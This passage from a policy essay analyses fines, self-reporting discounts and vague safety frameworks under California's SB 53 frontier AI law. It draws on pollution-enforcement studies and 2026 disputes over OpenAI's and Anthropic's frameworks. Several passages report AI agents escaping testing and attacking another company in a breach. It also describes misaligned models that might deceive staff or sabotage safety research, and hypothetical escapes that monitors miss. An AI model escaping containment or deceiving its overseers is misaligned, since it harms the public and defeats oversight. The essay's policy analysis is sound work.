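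The reputational figure is what remains after subtracting the other two estimates, so it could include unrelated effects, such as the disruption of replacing the managers responsible. The study also covers only firms that the authorities caught. Karpoff and colleagues roughly estimate the chance of being caught at 40% to 80%, depending on how many corrections to published accounts fixed innocent mistakes. Those firms had external auditors and a federal regulator, so the chance is probably much lower under SB 53.

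The result for pollution was very different. Firms lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, according to the abstract of *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005). According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured how share prices moved over two days around the first press report. Allegations reduced share values by 1.69% on average, and the part that might reflect lost reputation was too small to distinguish from zero.

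Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed this result and then repeated the analysis with newer data. Share prices fell by less than before, and the average reputational loss was still insignificant. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the firms' value.

The difference probably depends on whether the people harmed do business with the company. Investors lose money when a company falsifies its accounts, and they can refuse to finance it again. A polluter usually harms people downstream who buy nothing from it, so its customers have less reason to leave.

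A frontier developer could be in either position. A business that relies on an AI agent to handle confidential files has good reason to switch if the developer lied about the agent's security. The same business might not care that the developer skipped a test for help with biological weapons, since the victims would mostly be strangers. SB 53 is mainly concerned with catastrophic risks to the public, so the pollution studies are the closer comparison. A catastrophe would also hurt customers, but the fine would be irrelevant by then.

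Early figures from OpenAI do not show clearly whether the Hugging Face breach drove customers away. EconoTimes reports that revenue grew about 50% at both OpenAI and Anthropic, apparently from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, when the breach happened, so customers evidently did not leave in large numbers. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. The breach might have contributed, or customers might have preferred a competitor's models.

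### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. The fine was about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue and by far the largest that any regulator had imposed over privacy. When news of it leaked on 12 July, Facebook's shares rose by almost 2%, adding about $10 billion to the company's value.

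The rise in Facebook's share price did not prove that the fine was painless, though critics took it that way. Share prices respond to surprises, and in April Facebook had told investors to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. The settlement also removed the risk of a larger fine or of serious limits on how the company used personal data. Investors may have been relieved about that while still regarding $5 billion as a real loss.

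Facebook's shares fell by about 18% in eleven days in March 2018, after reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users. They recovered within two months. Investors seem to have feared at first that Facebook would lose users and face stricter regulation, and later to have stopped expecting either to be severe.

None of this settles whether the fine deterred future violations, because even the largest fine in history can be less than G divided by p. The share price does not show what Facebook gained by breaking the settlement (G). Rohit Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the deal, argued that the penalty was too small given the company's gains.

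### How one fine affects other companies

Other companies also learn from a fine that the authorities are willing to act. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, measured this effect at 217 large American pulp and paper mills. The mills reported their own water pollution every month, so the study is a useful comparison for self-certification.

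Between 1988 and 1996, the mills violated their limits for two common pollutants 423 times. Regulators imposed only 24 fines for these violations, averaging $48,000. Shimshack and Ward compared violation rates before and after each fine, controlling for inspections, earlier pollution, the season and differences between plants.

In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. The effect shrank to about 27% in the second year. Mills that weren't fined improved almost as much as the one that was. Lesser formal sanctions, such as notices and administrative orders, had no detectable effect in the study.

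The size of the fine seemed to matter much less than its existence. A fine that was 1% larger reduced violations by only about 0.11% more. A plausible explanation is that mills did not know whether their regulator would ever punish anyone, and a single fine raised their estimate of the probability of punishment. This supports the view Becker reports, that raising the probability of punishment deters more than raising its severity, at least for small fines.

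California's first penalty under SB 53 could have a similar effect. There are few frontier developers, and they watch one another closely, so a $1 million fine would quickly persuade them that the Attorney General enforces the Act. That might improve compliance with duties that cost little to meet, such as publishing complete reports.

A fine would do much less to prevent the early release. Even if it convinced every developer that punishment was certain, the expected penalty for one violation would rise only to $1 million, far below $192 million. The mills could presumably often meet their limits through better maintenance, which may have cost no more than the fines.

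Regulators imposed about six fines on the mills for every 100 violations, even though the mills had reported the violations themselves. One fine could cover several violations, so the true chance of punishment (p) was probably higher than 6%. Still, the p = 0.2 assumed in the illustrations may be too high for SB 53, where the state has to discover most violations first.

### Escalating penalties

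A legislature can keep first fines low and still threaten large ones by punishing repeated violations more severely. The EPA does this with air pollution by classing some plants as "high priority violators", which leads to closer scrutiny and higher fines.

Blundell and colleagues' 2019 draft describes a Texas oil refinery that entered this category in 2011 after workers closed the wrong valve and caused a leak. When the refinery had another minor release in 2012, the regulator doubled the fine because of its status. The refinery invested twice in pollution control, including better monitoring, and returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

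Blundell and colleagues used seven years of data on inspections, fines and investments at almost all American industrial plants in heavily polluting sectors. From the plants' behaviour, they estimated how unwelcome managers found each kind of enforcement. In the draft, high-priority status was as unwelcome to managers of an average plant as an extra fine of $10,900 every quarter. Investing in pollution control was as costly as a fine of $480,000.

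*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) simulated enforcement without escalating fines for repeat offenders. It found that damage from pollution would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that regulators would have to raise fines by 519% to keep the damage constant. These results come from a statistical model rather than an experiment, so they depend on its assumptions about how plants plan ahead. But they suggest that regulators can prevent much more damage with the same total fines by concentrating them on repeat offenders.

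New York and Illinois do a limited version of this by tripling the maximum fine to $3 million for later violations. At p = 0.2, that fine deters violations that gain a developer less than $600,000. That includes more of the paperwork violations, but the gain from the early release is far larger. SB 53's maximum does not rise for later violations.

Escalation also depends on speed. Air regulators can inspect a plant, fine it and raise its violation status within a year or two. If an SB 53 case took three years, a developer could release several more models before its first violation went on record. A system closer to the one for air pollution would put a developer under extra scrutiny soon after a first violation, for example by requiring an outside audit before each release until the developer had corrected the problem.

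### What could make up for a small fine

Developers face other losses besides SB 53's fines. Some of these could deter violations that the fines cannot.

#### Court orders

If a judge stopped sales of the $5 billion product, the developer would lose about $13.7 million a day. At p = 0.2, a suspension would have to last 70 days (14 / 0.2) to offset a two-week head start. That number is the same whether the product earns $5 million or $5 billion a year, so the penalty from a suspension scales with the size of the business.

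However, courts issue such orders to prevent further harm, not to punish, and a judge would probably let sales resume once the developer had run the missing test. At p = 0.2, a two-week halt gives an expected loss of about $38 million, which is only a fifth of the gain but nearly 200 times the expected cost of one SB 53 fine. A suspension would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, so judges have good reason to use it sparingly.

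The state would have to seek a suspension under another statute, such as the Unfair Competition Law. The paper mill evidence is a reason to doubt that orders milder than a suspension would work. Regulators of the mills mostly issued notices and orders to comply, which had no detectable effect on pollution. To be effective, an order needs to impose a loss on the company or carry a credible threat of punishment for disobedience.

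#### Disgorgement

Disgorgement takes away the profit from a violation and so grows with G, but it cannot by itself deter a firm that cares only about profit. A firm with an 80% chance of keeping $192 million and a 20% chance of giving it back still expects to profit. The state would still have to add a large fine to make the early release unattractive, about $767 million compared with $959 million without disgorgement.

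#### Customers and staff

AI companies may have more to lose from customers' distrust than oil refineries do. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's typical customer spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, so losing a customer means losing future growth as well as current revenue. Business customers can also move to a competing model more easily than most people can switch petrol suppliers. But they will leave only if they learn of the violation and care about it, and the pollution studies suggest that many would not care about a risk to strangers.

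Staff may care more, and skilled researchers can easily find work at a rival. Anthropic's revenue per employee has risen above $6.6 million a year, according to EconoTimes. That average does not measure what the company would lose if one researcher left, but losing a whole team could delay a model by far more than two weeks. The threat of resignations is strongest at companies whose staff joined because of a promise to develop AI safely, and weak at companies that recruit people who dislike safety rules.

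#### Personal liability

Fining a company does not necessarily deter the people who make its decisions. An executive who earns a bonus for an early launch keeps the bonus, while shareholders pay the fine. SB 53's civil penalties apply to the developer, not its managers.

Water pollution law punishes false reporting more severely. Shimshack and Ward note that employees who deliberately misreport discharges can go to prison. They found no sign that mills reported different pollution levels when an inspector was present, which suggests that most reports were honest. Facebook's 2019 settlement included a similar threat. It required the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance personally, and a false certification could expose him to civil or criminal penalties.

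Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, including Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, already face some risk. Karpoff and colleagues explain that, under the standard a Delaware court set in the Caremark case, shareholders can hold directors personally liable if their company does not comply with the law. They suggest that counting reputational losses could increase the sums at stake. Shareholders rarely win such suits, because they generally have to show that directors failed to oversee the company in good faith.

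Polinsky and Shavell favour fines over prison as long as the offender can afford to pay, because prison harms the prisoner and is expensive for the state. Every large developer could pay far more than $1 million. On this reasoning, California should raise SB 53's fines before it considers prison sentences. The argument is weaker when a manager's interests differ from the company's, since the manager may still have a reason to break the law even if the company faces a larger fine.

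#### Disclosure to shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. To sell them, the company had to file a registration statement describing its business and risks. The warnings fill 93 pages, according to CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

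Under federal securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the registration statement, usually without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the officers who signed the statement can also be personally liable unless they made a reasonable investigation.

Share buyers' losses could be much larger than SB 53's fines. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. If the company had hidden a serious safety failure and its discovery pushed the shares 10% below that price, the buyers would lose about $9.4 billion. At p = 0.2 the expected payment would be $1.9 billion, many times more than needed to deter the early release.

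But 93 pages of warnings also protect the company, because investors would struggle to claim that it hid a risk it had described to them. In a suit over Cambridge Analytica, however, a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Facebook had presented the misuse of data as only a possibility when it had already happened. A developer could face a similar claim if it warned that its agents might escape from testing but did not mention that they already had.

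Securities law applies less strictly to OpenAI, which has not yet sold shares to the public and does not have to publish regular reports for investors.

### Whether large fines would deter too much

A very large fine could also deter useful work. Developers might delay a model that helps doctors or programmers because they feared a billion-dollar penalty over a disputed sentence in their frameworks. Technology companies made a related argument against SB 53 itself. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the bill, warning that it would duplicate reporting and stifle innovation.

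Polinsky and Shavell partly answer this objection by noting that when a law punishes only those who fail to meet a standard, companies can avoid the fine by meeting it, however large the fine is. SB 53 mostly works this way, so a high maximum fine should not discourage a company from releasing a model that it has tested as promised.

The reply fails if the company cannot tell what the standard requires or the court makes a mistake. OpenAI called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous" in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan reports. A $959 million fine for an honest misreading would be excessive. Penalties are also hard to predict. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, could explain very little of the variation in fines for pollution. Legislators could reserve the largest penalties for deliberate or reckless violations,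 so that a reasonable misunderstanding would bring only a small fine.

Large fines could also encourage companies to hide violations. A developer that finds one in its own records has little reason to tell the state if reporting it would cost $1 billion. A discount for reporting would reduce this problem. If a company that stays quiet has a 20% chance of being fined $1 billion, it expects to pay $200 million. The state could charge companies that report themselves slightly less than that, which would give them a reason to come forward and leave violations almost as unattractive as before. Shimshack and Ward cite theoretical work showing that self-reporting need not weaken deterrence.

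The effect on smaller rivals depends on how legislators set the fine. A fixed maximum of $959 million could bankrupt a developer with $500 million in revenue, while OpenAI or Google could pay it. SB 53's $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smaller company and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. Large developers might therefore benefit from a fixed fine, because it threatens their smaller competitors more.

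A maximum based on the violator's gain would avoid most of this. Suppose a small company skips the same two-week test to release a product that earns $50 million a year. It gains about $1.9 million, so at p = 0.2 a fine of about $9.6 million would deter it. That fine would hurt a company with $500 million in revenue but not destroy it, and the company could avoid it by taking two weeks to run the test.

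## When developers are fined for breaking their own rules

SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a company can avoid a fine for skipping a safety test either by running the test or by never promising to run it. A larger fine, or a higher chance of being caught, therefore makes a demanding framework more expensive to publish. A factory cannot escape a pollution limit by promising less, because a regulator sets the limit.

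### How a promise gets weaker

Suppose a developer promises that its staff will review every alert from the software monitoring its AI agents within one hour. They try, but miss the deadline 20 times a year. If each miss carries a 20% chance of a $10,000 fine, the promise costs the company an expected $40,000 a year. If the fine rises to $1 million, the expected cost rises to $4 million a year.

The company could respond as legislators hope and hire a night shift, for perhaps $2 million a year. Or a lawyer could edit the framework in an afternoon:

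| Wording of the promise | What the state must prove |
|---|---|
| Staff review every alert within one hour. | One review took longer than an hour. |
| Staff review alerts promptly. | The delay was too long to count as prompt. |
| Staff review alerts promptly where appropriate. | The delay was too long, and the company had no good reason to think this alert could wait. |
| The company deletes the sentence. | There is no promise to break. |

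These edits make it harder for outsiders to compare companies, and none of them speeds up the review of alerts. They also weaken the position of an employee who reports slow reviews to the state, since whistleblower protection often depends on a reasonable belief that the company broke the law.

Companies have some reasons to avoid vague frameworks. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten topics, and customers may prefer a company that makes firm promises. But if the one-hour promise brings in $1 million a year in extra sales, the company will leave it in the framework when the expected cost in fines is $40,000 and remove it when that cost is $4 million. A higher fine can make the framework worse without making the company any safer.

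### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model that was the subject of a complaint under SB 53 in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to models that could remove the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and might deceive staff or sabotage safety research.

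The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it has both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

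The dispute comes from a difference between two neighbouring columns of a table. In the column describing the danger, OpenAI wrote that a model could escape its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The column listing the safeguards doesn't mention autonomy. The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, but OpenAI's fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less able to sabotage anything. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 version, had also concluded that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggered the safeguards.

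The state could also argue that the cybersecurity rule would add little if it applied only to autonomous models, because elsewhere in the framework OpenAI proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for autonomous models with a High rating in any category. OpenAI could answer that the passage about misalignment safeguards describes only a "potential response", while the cybersecurity rule is firm.

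Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. In the same system card, it wrote that the model's performance in hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only afterwards, would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report.

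The dispute arose partly because OpenAI was cautious. It rated the model High without definitive evidence because it could not rule out that level of ability. A less careful company might have waited for proof and avoided the allegation. Punishing OpenAI for this breach could encourage developers to delay inconvenient ratings, unless the state also punished unreasonable delay.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December. Bonta's November lawsuit centres on the Hugging Face breach.

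### Whether OpenAI crossed its "critical" threshold

That breach started a second argument about the same framework. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating is "Critical". A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

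In July, several safety experts argued that the models involved in the breach seemed to meet this definition, as Nolan (2026) reported in a second Fortune article. The models had exploited previously unknown flaws and attacked another company without human direction. Johnston thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but he acknowledged room for dispute because the flaws may not have included the most severe kinds, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system.

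OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and pointed instead to its ongoing review. It later said it had assessed earlier models as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach. It could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a forthcoming model that had not taken part.

OpenAI paused work on Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The pause suggests that the promise still had some force inside the company. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI also announced it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI argued that the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted its systems. Even if that is true, a company is not firmly bound by a threshold it can rewrite just as its models approach it.

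### Separate documents for legal and voluntary promises

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for its legal obligations, so by July a breach of the Preparedness Framework was probably not a breach of OpenAI's framework under SB 53. It remains unclear which document served that purpose between January and 28 May.

OpenAI identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its SB 53 framework. The document repeats the definition of a Critical cybersecurity model almost word for word, under the name "Tier 3", but leaves out the promise to halt development. OpenAI instead promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable" levels. It makes that judgment itself and "may" seek advice from outside experts.

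The legal document still contains some firm statements. OpenAI wrote that it continuously monitors the environments of its frontier models and runs models in isolation, with restricted outgoing connections by default. Bonta could cite these statements in a claim under SB 53 over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI would probably reply that they describe how it protects models from theft, not how it contains agents during a test.

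OpenAI has ordinary reasons to keep its legal document separate from its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, while SB 53's threshold is more than 50. The legal document also has to satisfy the EU's code of practice. No public evidence shows that OpenAI separated the documents because of the February dispute.

Whatever the motive, the arrangement lets a company make ambitious public promises without risking a fine each time it breaks one. That could preserve promises that lawyers would otherwise delete, but it also means SB 53's duty to follow a framework may not cover the most important ones. A company that misrepresented its compliance with a voluntary policy could still face a claim for a misleading statement, though the state would have to prove more than a broken promise.

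### Anthropic's pause commitment

In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the Act, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped from the voluntary policy its commitment to pause development or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

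- Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this did not show whether they were dangerous.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- No company could meet some of the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

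Competition was part of the argument. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic did not give SB 53 as a reason for the change. It cited the Act as a success because the law had adopted ideas that the policy helped to develop. Breaking the pause commitment would also not have violated the SB 53 framework, because the commitment was in the voluntary document. The change came less than two months after the Act took effect, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

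The episode shows that a burdensome promise can discourage candour even without a fine. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also point out that the commitment had an escape clause, which allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

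Anthropic replaced the commitment with a promise to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. It kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund concluded that an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it will not keep, though they worried competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

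### How specific the frameworks are

Most frameworks were vague before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition.

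Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues also found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They scored whether companies had made commitments, not the quality of those commitments, so a low score does not prove that a company behaves carelessly. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached the even harsher conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

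Ratings in 2026 were not much better. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded the safety frameworks of nine companies. The highest grade was a B−, and two companies received an F. The institute's grades and the percentages measure different things, so comparing them cannot show whether SB 53 made frameworks more or less specific. No court has yet imposed a penalty under the Act, so its effect on what developers promise is still mostly a prediction.

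### A firm that looks harder finds more to confess

The same problem affects reporting. Suppose AI agents escape from testing 50 times at each of two developers. One developer's monitors catch 80% of the escapes, so it knows of 40, while the other's catch 10%, so it knows of five. If both disclose every escape they know of, the more careful developer reports eight times as many and appears more dangerous.

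SB 53 adds to this problem because the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, so a developer doesn't have to report an incident it never discovers. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Meta has since disclosed one too. Other companies may have had no such failures, not noticed them or chosen not to mention them.

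Good monitoring is expensive. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new system for watching its most capable models during training adds roughly 20% to the computing required. If a company is also fined for each problem such a system finds, it has a second reason not to install one.

### A lower fine for those who report

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the theory behind lower fines for self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A lower fine preserves deterrence as long as it roughly equals the expected penalty for staying silent, and it also saves the state money.

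Suppose companies commit 100 violations. The state investigates and proves 20 of them, at a cost of $300,000 each, and fines the company $1 million each time. It then offers a fine of $199,000 to any company that reports itself first.

| | No discount | Discount for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of one violation to the company | $200,000 | $199,000 |
| Fines collected | $20 million | $19.9 million |
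| Cost of investigations | $6 million | Close to zero, if every company reports |

The state saves nearly $6 million. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they replace a 20% chance of losing $1 million with a certain payment of $199,000. The state must still be ready to investigate companies that stay silent, because if the chance of punishment fell to 2%, silence would cost only $20,000 on average and no company would pay $199,000 to confess.

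This example assumes that each company already knows what it did wrong. A developer that must first buy a monitoring system gains only $1,000 from each violation it finds and reports, so it has little reason to buy one. The discount has to be larger to encourage companies to search for violations. But a large discount makes deliberate violations cheaper, so the law should restrict it to violations that the company did not intend.

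### The EPA's audit policy

The EPA has offered such a discount since 1996. Under its audit policy, a company can avoid all of the part of a penalty that reflects the violation's gravity if it finds the violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days, corrects it promptly and takes steps to prevent another. A company that meets the other conditions but finds the violation by chance gets a 75% reduction in that part. The EPA can still collect the part based on what the company gained from the violation.

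The policy excludes repeated violations, violations that cause serious harm, and violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires.

The evidence on the policy is mixed. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork. Companies may have disclosed minor violations and kept quiet about serious ones, although audits may also be better at finding paperwork errors.

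Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these facilities less. Companies that volunteer may already be more committed to improving, so the policy may not account for all of these gains.

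These results suggest that leniency works best alongside inspections. Without inspections, developers offered a discount on fines under the frontier AI laws might confess mostly to late reports and missing paragraphs.

### Leniency for AI developers

SB 53 has no provision that reduces fines for developers that report their own violations. A judge might treat a reported violation as less severe, and the Attorney General can settle for less, but a developer cannot rely on either.

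Legislators could promise a large, fixed reduction in the fine to a developer that corrects an unintended breach of its framework and reports it within, say, 21 days. They should exclude developers that knew of the breach earlier, or that report it only after a journalist or employee has revealed it. Near misses often break no law, so protecting them from being counted as violations would matter more than offering a discount.

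The reduction would have to cover more than SB 53's penalty to persuade developers to confess. A developer that confessed to California could still face a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, a suit from another state, and private plaintiffs who used the confession as evidence. Protecting it from all of these would be unfair to anyone it had injured. A reasonable compromise would reduce civil penalties in the states with frontier AI laws, but not compensation for victims.

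### Minimum content and notice

Requiring minimum content in developers' rules would at least partly stop them from deleting their promises, which leniency does not do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) noted that the bill set no standards for disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the result as "disclosure of intentions".

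Legislators could set a minimum that requires every developer to name the test for each threshold, the result that counts as crossing it, the safeguard that follows and the person who decides. They can require a developer to state a number without choosing it themselves. This would help answer the objection that fixed rules would soon be out of date, which Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds supports. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice already found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A modest minimum would therefore require only what some companies already do.

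Developers could still choose easy tests, so officials or auditors would need some power to reject meaningless ones. Legislators could also set lower fines for breaking promises that go beyond the minimum, which would give developers less reason to remove those promises.

SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to its safety framework to publish the change. If the law instead required publication 30 days before a developer weakened a promise, staff, customers and officials could object while the old promise still applied. OpenAI could not then have relied on a clarification that it published alongside GPT-5.3-Codex.

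It can be hard to tell whether a change weakens a framework. Anthropic's February revision, for example, removed a pause commitment but added risk reports, and the company issued three more versions by the end of May. A simpler rule would hold each model to the framework in force when the developer began its safety tests. The developer could strengthen its safeguards at any time, but could not lower the standard for a model after seeing disappointing test results.

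### Honest mistakes

SB 53 already exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The committee listed this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill in response to opposition, but it also benefits the public. Without it, a developer would have a reason to publish as little as possible about its tests, because any sentence might later prove wrong.

The statement must be reasonable as well as made in good faith. If good faith were enough, an executive could benefit from never looking at the test results. Courts could treat a failure to run ordinary tests as unreasonable, which would make careful testing a developer's best defence.

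The exemption covers false statements but not breaches of a framework. OpenAI could argue that it honestly and reasonably believed it had complied when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. That might defeat a claim over its public statements, but OpenAI would still have broken its framework if a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading.

Extending the exemption to such breaches would protect a developer that misread a difficult passage. It would also reward ambiguous drafting, since the developer wrote the passage and could later choose the reading that suited it. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, and legislators could apply the same principle to frameworks. They would have to say so expressly, because courts tend to read laws that impose penalties in the defendant's favour. A fair rule would reduce the fine for an honest misreading but still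 require the developer to add the missing safeguard.
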